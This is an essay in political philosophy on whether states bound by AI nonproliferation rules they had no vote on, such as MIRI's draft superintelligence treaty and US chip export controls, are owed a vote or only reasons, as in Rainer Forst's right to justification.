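# The right to justification for states bound by AI rules they had no vote on

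## How AI rules could bind states that had no vote

The right to justification is the idea, developed chiefly by the German political philosopher Rainer Forst, that whoever subjects other people to a rule owes them reasons they could accept as free and equal persons. The idea bears on a current dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have drafted international agreements that would restrict the most powerful AI in every country but leave the decisions to a few governments, or in one draft to only two. The United States already uses its own regulations to decide who abroad may buy the chips that such systems run on. Most states have no vote in these decisions. Perhaps they ought to have one, or perhaps good reasons and a chance to object would be enough.

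AI nonproliferation policies aim to stop more states or groups from gaining dangerous AI capabilities or the chips needed to build them. The name and much of the thinking come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. An excluded state is one that AI rules are meant to bind or constrain but that has no vote in making them. It need not be poor or hostile, or even outside the agreement.

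Very few states could build the systems at issue. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, finds that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have the energy, computing power, data, talent and capital needed for frontier models (the most capable of their day). Chip supply is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the lithography machines that print them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear trade, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

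Rule-making has been nearly as concentrated. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven rich democracies of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states belonged to none. (Stauffacher, citing the same UN report, gives the second figure as 118.) In July 2026 the UN convened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to everyone. The international response is still, in Chesterman's description, overwhelmingly non-binding, and the enforceable measures come from elsewhere.

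### A draft agreement with two deciders

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide limit on AI development comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they call many of its numbers guesses. The proposal is useful here because its articles specify what a given state could and could not do.

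The draft agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt among willing states would gain little time. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and if both countries paused, the next actor would probably get there in a couple of years. The halt therefore has to reach states that never agreed to it, and it probably could, because the chips come from so few places. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and armed themselves. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so their agreement could not tolerate similar holdouts.

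An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections of suspect sites. It also appoints, and can recall, the head of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the regime from day to day. Any positive step by the Council needs consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the two initial members can block each other. Other powerful states may join the Council later, but which ones would join is left to bargaining, and no article gives any state a claim to a seat.

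A state that signs without sitting on the Council has little say. It can send a representative to the division that draws the line between permitted and forbidden research, propose amendments, which the Council "is not obligated to adopt", and attend a review conference every three years. The Council may also invite selected parties into its debates. But amendments take effect by consensus of the Council alone, once it has circulated them with an explanation of their rationale and expected effects. The team's commentary describes such revisions as requiring substantial support from the parties, but the article itself contains no such requirement. An ordinary member would therefore consent once, on signing, to rules that two other states could later rewrite, so it too is an excluded state in the sense given above.

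The limits themselves fall on everyone, the two deciders included. The draft counts the arithmetic that goes into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train. That is a little below the 3 × 10^24 that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility. Either can refuse. A laboratory in Nairobi or Seoul would need both signatures.
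- Below 10^22 FLOP, training is free of oversight.

Models that exist before the agreement starts face a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. This limit is derived from the training thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. At a realistic rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach the lower threshold in a little over seven days and the upper one only after two years. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore reach the lower threshold fairly easily, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. If waiting poses a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can change these thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the Council must approve the change.

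Verification applies less evenly than the limits do. Inspections may be less intrusive at facilities that a state considers sensitive, such as military ones, and Scher and colleagues concede that this could hurt the agreement if other states see it as unfair.

### What happens to states that never join

Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips of a kind that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, parties refuse by default to sell non-parties any AI chips or the equipment to make them. They also need authorisation to sell non-parties other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include many ordinary processors. A non-party could still rent computing power in a party's monitored data centres, although the commentary raises the possibility of banning that too. Parties may not fund, host or teach prohibited research anywhere. Article X encourages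 but does not require them to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries.

In a separate post on holdouts, MIRI adds import bans on AI services from those countries, restrictions on raw materials for their AI industry, and the risk of arrest for researchers who move there to escape the rules. It also offers incentives to join, including access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help, and cost-sharing for lower-income states. The aim is to turn outsiders into members, and MIRI openly says that staying out should bring serious disadvantages.

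Article XII goes furthest. Where there is credible evidence that any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", is pursuing superintelligence or is about to, the draft lets a member take "protective actions", including sabotage by cyber operation, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first except in emergencies. Members may not use protective actions as a pretext for regime change or annexation. Each action comes with a public statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, giving its protective purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. But only parties can use the dispute procedure, which expressly covers misuse of protective actions, so a non-party whose data centre a member had destroyed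 could not bring a complaint under the agreement.

A state cannot return to its earlier position by withdrawing. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either hand its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment over to Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. It can still face protective actions after it leaves.

MIRI's draft is unusually severe, but its structure is less unusual. Belfield proposes an NPT for AI chips, under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its domestic regulation. Certification would depend on the state's own laws rather than on whether it had joined a ban on superintelligence, and the agency would also have a mandate to share benefits. Both proposals still use access to chips as leverage, and the pressure would fall on countries without chip factories.

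### Measures that already reach outsiders

A country can impose export controls without a treaty. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips through its Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and it claims authority over American technology even after that technology has left the country. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for about 40 countries by late 2026. They also needed licences for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operated.

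BIS went further with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule closes a gap that let companies that could not buy the chips rent them in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the control can follow chips that are already installed, so a foreign owner who later starts renting capacity to a Chinese firm needs US permission first. One H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. MIRI's threshold of 16 is much stricter but is not in force.

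The same rule requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. It also rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers and which BIS had already said it would not enforce. The new rule is interim, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, two months after it began to apply.

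AI rules could also affect outsiders through clubs of states, such as Pax Silica, a US-led coalition launched in December 2025 that ties together supplies of minerals, chips, computing power and AI among trusted partners. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes its purpose as competing with China and counts eleven state signatories at its announcement. By October 2026, a column in the *Philippine Star*, *Pax Silica* (2026), counted 24, with Taiwan taking part as a non-signatory. On 15 November, the United States and nine of the other signatories signed a further San Francisco Declaration. Its text, as printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), reaffirms cooperation on enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technologies and resolves to set up working groups. Such a declaration puts pressure on outsiders by giving members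 access to things that others cannot get, although it does not forbid outsiders from doing anything.

The United States still makes the decisions about chips, so *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) seems to overstate the case in saying that Pax Silica, whose membership is conditional on geopolitical alignment, already decides who may buy computing power. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates all signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same week that the BIS rule came out, but membership gave them neither a say over the rule nor an exemption from it. Singapore is on the list of new licence destinations. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so are the Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities, and Israeli chip designers lost the chance to qualify for one of the rule's easier routes.

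Schoemaker's broader complaint still holds. States that will probably never host a frontier laboratory have to choose among governance models designed by others, and having these options is treated as freedom to choose. A government's decision to join also does not settle the matter at home. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that the Philippines expected to sign the coalition's framework agreement before the end of 2026, while activists opposed it, partly over the alleged displacement of farming and fishing communities by a planned industrial hub.

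### Two arguments for a vote, and a rule about treaties

Democratic theorists have two principles that could give outsiders a vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. That would enfranchise practically the whole world, since a failed halt could kill people in both Peru and California, and a successful one would deprive both of whatever good the missing systems might have done. The usual objection is that the principle is too broad, because almost any decision affects almost everyone a little, and that nobody can tell who will be affected until the options are known. Under the all-subjected principle, the say belongs to those who have to live under the rules. Ordinary signatories of MIRI's draft plainly qualify, but non-parties are harder to classify. A country that merely cannot buy chips has received no order, whereas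 one that must stay under the training limits or risk an attack on its data centres has received something very like an order. On that reading, it would be entitled to a vote as well.

International law lets states refuse to be bound by a treaty they have not joined, but does not give them a vote on its terms. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan, which they would encourage to declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspection, much as it already does with the NPT. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would then follow the rules without being a party to the agreement.

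The third-state rule gives other states limited protection. Most of MIRI's draft treaty puts duties on its own members not to sell, teach or shelter. Outside trade agreements, no state has a right to buy chips from others, so a refusal to sell imposes no treaty obligation on the buyer. US export controls are not a treaty, so the rule does not cover them. A state can therefore remain legally free to build advanced AI but be unable to get the chips it needs.

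The UN Charter prohibits force against any state, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and the members of an agreement cannot waive that protection for a country that never signed. They can promise one another not to treat a strike as aggression, as they do in Article XII, but the promise does not bind the target. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues also appeal to self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which they extend to cover pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers would dispute that extension.

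The two governments whose participation the scheme needs are unlikely to concede a vote to every state, and MIRI's team defends the small Council on the ground that an agreement requiring fewer consents can adapt more quickly. A weaker claim is that those who make the rules owe outsiders reasons and some way of challenging them, but not votes. The public statement that accompanies a protective action and the comment period on the BIS rule already provide part of this. How much more an excluded state would need before it could reasonably settle for such measures depends on what counts as a reason. Forst's right to justification is the most developed answer to that question, though it is far from obvious that it requires less than a vote.

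## Forst's right to justification

Forst teaches political theory and philosophy in Frankfurt. *The Right to Justification by Rainer Forst* (Benhabib, Flynn and colleagues, 2015), a symposium on his work, places him in the most recent generation of the Frankfurt School of critical theory. He starts from the work of an older member of that school, Jürgen Habermas. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas proposed a discourse principle, that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. By rational discourse he means, roughly, a discussion open to all of them, in which anyone may question any claim and only the better argument is supposed to decide the outcome.

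The word "could" causes trouble because real people seldom reach unanimity on anything important. The test therefore has to be about what they would agree to under better conditions, and each side in a dispute can say that its opponents would agree if they reasoned properly. Forst keeps the idea that valid norms must hold up in argument among the people who live under them. He adds a personal right to that argument and two criteria, reciprocity and generality, which people can apply while they still disagree.

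### From making a claim to owing a reason

Someone who says that lying is wrong means that everyone has a duty not to lie, and that she may demand this of anyone and anyone may demand it of her. In *The Right to Justification*, Forst (2012) calls this a claim that the norm is reciprocally and generally valid. He then asks what she would need to justify the claim. Because the norm is meant to hold between any two people, her reasons must also hold between any two people, not only within her own circle. Forst calls the argument recursive because it works back from what a person claims to the conditions for claiming it.

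Forst's general principle of justification holds that people must justify an answer to a practical question in the way its claim to validity requires. A man who says that monastic life is right for him needs much less justification than one who says that everybody should live like a monk. Under this principle, anyone who asserts a moral norm has a duty to justify it to everyone it would bind, and each of them has a right to demand the reasons. This right amounts to a qualified veto, which blocks norms that lack the required justification but not norms that someone merely dislikes.

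So far, the argument shows what people commit themselves to when they claim that a norm is right. It has less force against someone who makes no such claim. If a government cut off another country's supply of chips and explained only that it had the power to do so, it would have asserted no norm, and the recursive argument would not commit it to anything.

Forst therefore also relies on an idea from Kant. In *The Justification of Basic Rights*, Forst (2017) argues that every person is an equal normative authority, and that respecting people as ends in themselves means subjecting them to no norm that nobody could justify to them as equals. He does not base this on any further value or interest. He also concedes that a procedure for making norms yields only as much moral force as people put into it at the start. The concession seems right, and it means that he has no proof that would persuade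 a determined sceptic. He can show that the sceptic must stop claiming that the rule is justified, but governments rarely want to give up that claim. The American chip rule and MIRI's draft agreement both come with a rationale, and offering a rationale in public means taking part in the argument over whether a rule is justified.

### Three ways for a laundry rule to fail

The criteria are easier to see in a small case. Suppose some residents of a block of twelve flats with one laundry room propose that nobody should wash clothes on Sundays.

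Reciprocity of content means that people may not refuse others what they claim for themselves. If the proposers want an exception only for their own households because they have babies and a lot of washing, they are claiming Sunday use on the basis of need while denying it to neighbours who need it just as much. Under this criterion, they may extend the exception to everyone in the same position or give it up, but they may not keep it only for themselves.

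Next, suppose that they drop the exception and argue that Sunday is the Lord's day. This breaks reciprocity of reasons, which forbids people to simply assume that others share their values and interests, or to appeal to a higher truth that the others do not accept. The belief is a good reason for the believers to leave their own washing until Monday. Forst calls reasons of this kind ethical, meaning that they can guide a person or a community even though outsiders may reasonably reject them. He asks believers only to see that a rule for the whole building needs reasons of another kind, not to regard their faith as mere opinion. A neighbour who says, with the best intentions, that a day without chores would be good for everyone also breaks the criterion, because she has projected her own idea of a good week onto people who may not want it.

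Generality means that everyone a norm affects must be able to share the reasons for it, and that nobody's objections may be left out. The owners might agree unanimously and still fail this requirement if they never asked the nurse who sublets a room on the third floor. In *The Right to Justification*, the group that justifies a norm must be the same as the group for which it is valid.

Forst is somewhat imprecise about who is owed a justification, referring sometimes to the people a norm affects and sometimes to those subject to it. The difference hardly matters in the laundry room example, although a neighbor who hears the machines is affected without being subject to the rules. It matters a good deal for chips, because the all-affected and all-subjected principles may give different answers about whether a country that merely cannot buy them is owed a justification.

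A better rule bans running the machines between eleven at night and six in the morning because the noise travels up the pipes and keeps people awake. Everyone in the building needs sleep and would ask the others to respect that. The nurse may still object that she works nights and sleeps during the day. She isn't asking for a privilege or imposing a private creed, so the others have to answer her, perhaps by insulating the pipes or by keeping the machines off for part of the morning too. After that, some residents will still want the quiet hours to start at ten and others at midnight, and neither side violates either criterion.

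Forst deals with such remaining disagreements by separating two kinds of rejection. People reject a claim morally when it violates reciprocity or generality, and politically when it violates neither but they think a better decision was available. In matters that determine people's basic standing, only reasons of equal respect count. In other matters, a decision reached through a fair procedure can bind those who disagree with it, so a resident may accept the eleven o'clock rule as legitimate without thinking it the best one. Forst admits that people hotly dispute which matters belong in which class, and he thinks that only reciprocity and generality, strictly applied, can settle this. In a global agreement on AI, the exact number of operations at which a training limit begins looks rather like the choice between ten o'clock and midnight, but whether some states may set that number without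 the others looks like a question of standing.

### Why the test asks about rejection

In his critical study *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, the philosopher Thomas Besch (2020) uses marital rape to show why we can't simply ask whether everybody in fact accepts a rule. Some husbands believe that marriage entitles them to force their wives to have sex. They cannot accept a prohibition from their actual point of view, so the prohibition would fail this test. A rule permitting marital rape would also fail, because nearly everyone else rejects it. Marital rape would then be neither forbidden nor allowed, and the same would happen with every norm that somebody seriously contests.

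A party's acceptance of a rule can also wrongly suggest that the rule is justified. Subtenants who fear losing their rooms will agree to almost any laundry rule, and a small country that depends on a large one for its defence may sign whatever the large one proposes.

Forst asks for reasons that people could share, whether or not they currently do. When one side supports its claim with reciprocal and general reasons and the other refuses on grounds that fail those criteria, he tentatively concludes that nobody can reasonably reject the claim, even without consensus. His example is same-sex marriage. Its supporters ask for a right that others already enjoy. Opponents who are free to marry deny others a right that they have themselves, and if they defend the privilege with religious doctrine, they also fail on reciprocity of reasons. Their opposition does not make the claim unjustified, even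 if it never ends.

Forst treats justification as a discussion whose first addressees are the people affected, so the test does not let an observer decide everything alone. In the 2017 paper, he says that an order has to be justifiable both in actual procedures and in our best judgement of what equals could defend to one another. Relying on only one of these would be unsafe, because those who run a meeting can rig it, and an observer who consults nobody will tend to get the nurse's timetable wrong. Forst's basic rights include a claim to take part in improving the procedures, so that the two kinds of justification come closer together.

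Forst took the phrase "not reasonable to reject" from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who uses it differently. For Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He judges whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing the burden a principle would place on the person who does worst under it with the burdens the alternatives would place on other people. In the laundry room example, he would weigh the nurse's lost washing day against the disturbance to her neighbours. This takes judgement about how strong the reasons are, and Scanlon offers no formula for it.

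Forst replaces that judgement with his two criteria, which he thinks define "reasonable" more precisely than Scanlon did. They test whether the person objecting wants a privilege or is imposing her outlook on others, so they can identify a self-serving objection without a scale for burdens. They help less when two honest objections conflict, as with the quiet hours. There Scanlon at least has a further question to ask, while Forst has to send everyone back to a fair procedure.

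Scanlon's and Forst's theories also differ over who does the reasoning. In principle, one careful person could carry out Scanlon's comparison for everybody. If the drafters of an AI treaty had conscientiously weighed an absent state's interests, that state might have no complaint under his test, unless it could reasonably reject the principle that let the drafters do the weighing. Under Forst's theory it would have a complaint in either case, because nobody had justified the treaty to it.

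### Standing before shares

Forst thinks it is misleading to treat justice as a question of what each person should get, as many theories do. In *Transnational Justice and Democracy*, Forst (2011) illustrates this approach with a mother who has to divide a cake. Philosophers argue over whether the slices should be equal, or whether it is enough that nobody goes hungry. They tend to leave out who baked the cake and, more importantly, who gets to be the mother. Two people may lack the same goods, one because of an earthquake and the other because of exploitation. Both need help, but only the second has suffered an injustice, and a theory based only on quantities of goods cannot distinguish the two cases.

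In *The Right to Justification*, Forst makes the point with a story. A man works twelve hours a day in a gold mine in a poor country, for wages that hardly feed his family. Most of the mine's capital comes from richer countries, and its profits go to the owners, their partners, the state and the local elite. A new Global Court of Distributive Justice invites him to plead his case and gives him lawyers. The first argues that everyone with the means has a duty to help people who lack food, housing, health care and basic schooling, and the miner dismisses him. The second argues that each human being should have enough for a decent life. The miner rejects this too because, like the first lawyer, she leaves out his exploitation and his powerlessness to change it.

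MIRI's draft and its companion post offer to cover part of lower-income states' costs and give them access to the coalition's computers. As in the miner's case, this might leave those states materially better off than they would otherwise be, but it gives them no more control over the agreement.

Forst concludes from the cake and the mine that the first question of justice is about power, meaning people's effective ability to demand justifications, offer their own and challenge false ones. He therefore distinguishes two levels of justice. Fundamental justice requires a basic structure of justification, the institutions through which those who live under norms can ask for reasons, contest them and help decide. Full justice requires a justified basic structure, meaning social and political arrangements that have actually withstood that process. In the block of flats, fundamental justice would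 mean that every household, including subtenants, can call a meeting, hear the grounds for a rule and help settle it. The building reaches full justice when the resulting rules and charges can be defended to everyone there.

Fundamental justice comes first because nobody can establish full justice without it. Even if a benevolent landlord set the ideal laundry timetable, the residents would have no way to show that it was ideal or to change it when their lives changed. Forst also calls the fundamental level minimal, though it demands more than that word suggests. He wants members to have real opportunities to shape their institutions, and he wants justificatory power to be distributed as evenly as possible. Formal permission to speak is not enough, because a person who lacks education, information or access to public debate can do little with a right to ask questions. The same is presumably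 true of a foreign ministry with no one on its staff who understands chip controls.

It is unclear who should design the first structure, since no just procedure yet exists for designing it. Forst answers that the right to justification already supplies the structure's minimum content by moral argument. That minimum is whatever people need to count as equals in the discussion, since nobody can reciprocally deny them this. The participants then interpret and revise the minimum themselves, and Forst offers no blueprint beyond it.

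### Outside the state

Forst's right to justification might apply only among fellow citizens. John Rawls tied social justice to a society that cooperates over generations. Between peoples, he recognised little beyond basic human rights and a duty of assistance. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that we owe justice only to those with whom we share strong political institutions, such as a state that makes law in its citizens' name and compels them to obey it. On either view, an excluded state could call a chip embargo unkind or unwise, and perhaps illegal, but could hardly call it unjust in the way citizens call a law unjust, because it shares no such institutions with the United States.

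Forst replies that Rawls and Nagel treat the existence of institutions of justice as a premise of claims to justice, when it should be the conclusion. People demand such institutions because someone is ruling them arbitrarily. If the demand made sense only where the institutions already existed, nobody could have condemned an absolute monarchy, or the lawless rule of the strong in a state of nature, for lacking them. He therefore separates the institutions that realise justice from the practices that make it necessary. These practices include "negative cooperation", his term for coercion, exploitation and other relations in which some people dominate others. He defines domination as rule without adequate justification. It occurs across borders as well as within them, and those who exercise it always owe the people under it a structure of justification.

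For Forst, structures of justification have to follow the particular relations of power. They must be concrete enough to turn domination into justification, yet general enough to leave room for dispute about where the domination lies. Different fields may therefore need different groupings, and the people entitled to take part need not coincide with the citizens of any one state. Forst does not need to show that the world as a whole already resembles a state, an argument he thinks cosmopolitan philosophers can hardly win. Nor does he require a world government. In his account of global justice, he wants institutions that give a voice to poorer states, including the disadvantaged people within them and not only their rulers.

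For Forst, curbing domination through effective contestation is already democratic progress. But he insists, against Philip Pettit, that a full structure of justification must also let people author the rules.

Forst's account is weakest on when people are owed a structure of justification. If domination means rule without justification, we seem to have to judge whether the rule is justified before we can say that anyone is owed a structure, but the structure was supposed to help us make that judgment. Forst's text allows a better reading, on which a stable relation of power that needs justification is enough. But power of some sort is everywhere, and even a shopkeeper who turns away a customer has a little of it. Forst looks for social relations with a minimally stable structure, and he trusts critical social science to find them. By that measure, one supplier's refusal to sell would probably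 not count if buyers had many other suppliers. American control over chips looks much more like rule. Buyers have few alternatives because American companies lead in designing the most advanced chips, even though TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and the controls still apply to the chips in third countries after the sale.

### Besch's regress

Besch's main complaint is that Forst explains what makes a rejection reasonable only by repeating his own criteria. On the reading Besch thinks most promising, a claim is justified if it rests on reasons nobody can reasonably reject. Forst explains "reasonably" as "reciprocally and generally", and Besch takes this to mean that the rejection must itself meet the requirement of reciprocal and general justification, which makes the standard circular.

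Suppose the residents want to know whether the laundry room's quiet hours are justified, and the proposed reason is that people need sleep. They must find out whether anyone can reasonably reject this reason. A student on the top floor says that the noise is faint and that late evening is her only free time, but her objection counts only if it rests on reasons that nobody can reasonably reject. A neighbour answers that sound carries further on the lower floors, and his answer must pass the same test. Each test requires another of the same kind, and none supplies an independent measure of the reasonable, so the residents can never establish that the rule is justified. Besch concludes that no one can have a duty to meet such a standard, since no one could ever identify what the duty requires.

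Besch considers two replies Forst could make. The first is that all justification is provisional and that tomorrow may bring a better objection. Besch does not object to that in itself, but he distinguishes lacking some of the evidence from being unable, even in principle, to tell when the condition is met, and he thinks Forst is in the second position. The second reply is to build more content into the word "reasonable". If Forst tests the addition by the original standard, the regress returns. If he tests it by the enriched standard, that standard may justify itself for bad reasons. Besch imagines fundamentalists who define a reasonable person as one who puts True Doctrine first, then consult people who are reasonable in that sense and find that they all agree with the definition.

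Besch's remedy is to decide beforehand, on substantive grounds, how much influence people should have over justification, and to set the bar for a reasonable objection accordingly. If the bar is very high, ordinary people can rarely make an objection that counts, and if it is very low, the marital rapist regains his veto. Forst is unlikely to accept this remedy. As Besch notes in another paper, Forst wants categorical grounds for basic rights and does not want to rest them on interests or ideals that people can reasonably reject. People could also reasonably reject a prior theory of how much influence each person deserves.

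A better reply is that the two criteria can rule out some claims before anyone decides what is reasonable. To apply reciprocity of content, the residents compare what the proposers claim with what they deny to others, and an exemption for the proposers' own babies fails immediately. Besch himself calls this part of the theory relatively straightforward and sets it aside as unproblematic. Reciprocity of reasons can similarly be read as a check on whether an argument depends on a creed or an interest that the other side does not have. Many chains of objections would then end after a step or two, because someone had plainly asked for a privilege or appealed to a revelation.

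This fits Forst's view that one of the main functions of public deliberation is to discredit bad claims. It also fits his account of validity, on which a claim that has survived the objections so far stands until somebody brings a reciprocal and general reason against it.

On this reply, the criteria can still filter out bad reasons, but they don't give the residents a way to certify good ones. Even the filtering takes judgement, because people have to agree on what counts as the same claim. An opponent of same-sex marriage may say that he denies nobody anything, since every adult is free to marry someone of the opposite sex. That description satisfies reciprocity of content. To reject it, we have to say that what he values in his own right is the freedom to marry the person he loves, which is already a substantive judgement about what equal standing involves. Forst can fairly answer that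 equal standing was his premise from the beginning. But states can also describe a rule in a way that makes it look reciprocal. A ban on large training runs, worded identically for everyone, treats a country that already has frontier models and a country that has none as like cases, and neither criterion can settle whether they are alike without further argument.

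## Whether being owed reasons is less than having a vote

A government that asks for a justification of an AI rule could want several things. The rule-makers could meet some of these requests by publishing a paragraph in an official journal, but others would take the decision away from them. Whether being owed reasons is less than having a vote depends on which of these the government gets.

| What the outsider has | What the rule-makers must do | What they remain free to do |
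|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publish the rule | Make any rule, for any reason or none |
| A stated reason | Say publicly what the rule is for | Give a reason that convinces only themselves |
| A reason it could accept | Rest the rule on reciprocal and general grounds | Work out those grounds alone, without asking anybody |
| A hearing | Listen to the outsider's case | Change nothing |
| Review | Answer to a body that can amend or overturn the rule | Write the rule without the outsider in the first place |
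| A qualified veto | Give up a rule when they cannot reciprocally and generally reject an objection to it | Override any objection that fails this test |
| A vote | Count the outsider's choice along with everyone else's | Outvote it without replying |

The rows run roughly from the concession that is easiest to grant to the hardest, but a state that has one may not have those above it. A rule can rest on reasons the outsider could accept without any institution being involved. A careful drafter working alone in Washington might find such reasons, although the outsider would have trouble knowing this without a hearing or a review. A state can also get a hearing on a rule for which nobody has offered a decent reason.

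Most of what outsiders have now, or would have under MIRI's draft, comes from the top of the table. The American chip rule of November 2026 gives Malaysia notice, a stated reason and a late chance to comment. If a member destroyed a non-party's data centre under MIRI's draft, the non-party would get a stated reason but no hearing, and it could not start a review. As the first members of the draft's Executive Council, the United States and China could block a decision without giving a reason, which is a stronger power than anything in the table.

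### One vote among 193

Suppose all 193 member states of the United Nations met to adopt AI rules by simple majority, with one vote each, so that 97 votes carried a proposal. The proposal would let countries that have already trained a model above 10^24 operations continue training such models and bar all other countries from starting. Kenya votes against it because the leading countries would keep for themselves what they refuse to others.

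If 97 other states are in favour, the rule passes and nobody has to answer Kenya. Its vote changes the result only when the other 192 states split evenly, 96 against 96. If each of them tossed a coin, that would happen about 5.8 percent of the time. If each independently had a 60 percent chance of voting for the rule, it would happen about 0.1 percent of the time. Real states vote in blocs, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the chance of one vote deciding the result falls once an assembly leans one way.

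With a qualified veto, Kenya would be able to block the rule. Its objection is that the rule breaks reciprocity, and that objection is just as good if all 192 other states support it.

If the proposal were instead a cap on every country, and Kenya opposed it only because it wanted an exemption for its own national laboratory, the others could reject its objection as a request for a privilege. A qualified veto alone would then not let Kenya stop the cap. With a vote, Kenya could still vote no, and it would defeat the cap if the other states were evenly split. A vote has the same weight whatever the reason behind it, even if there is none, but its effect depends on how everyone else votes. A qualified veto can block a proposal no matter how many states support it, but only if the objection is good enough. Each can therefore block some proposals that the other can't, so neither power includes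 the other.

A vote can also help pass a rule, whereas a veto can only stop one. Some excluded states may fear superintelligence more than they want chips, and a right to block rules would do little for a small country that wanted stricter limits than the great powers did.

Votes only need to be counted, but somebody has to judge whether an objection is reciprocal and general. If the rule-makers judge, they can dismiss whatever they dislike, and the veto becomes only a right to be heard. If an independent body judges, the veto becomes a form of review against Forst's two criteria. If nobody does, Kenya has a moral claim that it can press in public. The political theorist David Owen describes Forst's right as a qualified veto in his foreword to *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* (Forst 2014), but he does not say who decides when an objection qualifies.

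### Neyer's proposal to replace democracy

Within a state, territorial borders determine whom a decision covers, and democracy lets people change decisions when circumstances change. Kjaer argues in *Why Justification* that both are missing or only partly available beyond the state, and that theorists and institutions turned to justification to compensate. On that account, people are offered reasons as a substitute for votes they cannot have.

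The political scientist Jürgen Neyer openly defends replacing democracy with justice as the standard for judging the European Union. In *Justice, Not Democracy* (2010), he argues that critics hold the EU to a democratic standard it has no fair chance of meeting, and that they should ask instead what it contributes to justice across borders. That question would direct attention to unequal power and to whatever prevents justifiable outcomes. He insists that this corrects the standard rather than lowering it. According to the publisher's summary of his later book (Neyer 2012), he goes further and calls the concepts of state and democracy "essentially useless" for justifying what the EU does.

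Dutceac Segesten (2013), in *Book Review*, summarizes Neyer's argument that the EU cannot be a democracy. On this view, democracy needs an authority that can punish people who break the law, and only nation states have that capacity. The EU relies on its member states to carry out its decisions voluntarily, so measuring it against democracy will always turn up failures. Neyer therefore replaces democracy with the right to justification. Institutions that curtail citizens' freedom must give good reasons, and an independent arbiter must judge how good those reasons are, but citizens need not have a vote.

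Neyer argues for adding justification to a union whose members already vote. Member governments vote on EU laws in the Council, and citizens elect the European Parliament. He thinks the main obstacle to a justified EU is that national parliaments have too small a part in its constitutional process, and he wants them and the European Parliament to control more of its law-making. An excluded state has no such say over the US Commerce Department, so his argument gives weak support for offering that state reasons in place of a vote.

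The step about enforcement also applies poorly to AI rules. Dutceac Segesten doubts it even for the EU, which has made companies such as Microsoft pay fines. A regime that enforces its limits with licence penalties, or in MIRI's draft with military strikes, plainly has coercive power, so its designers could not cite a lack of it to excuse doing without democracy. They might still argue separately that the world has no single people to govern itself.

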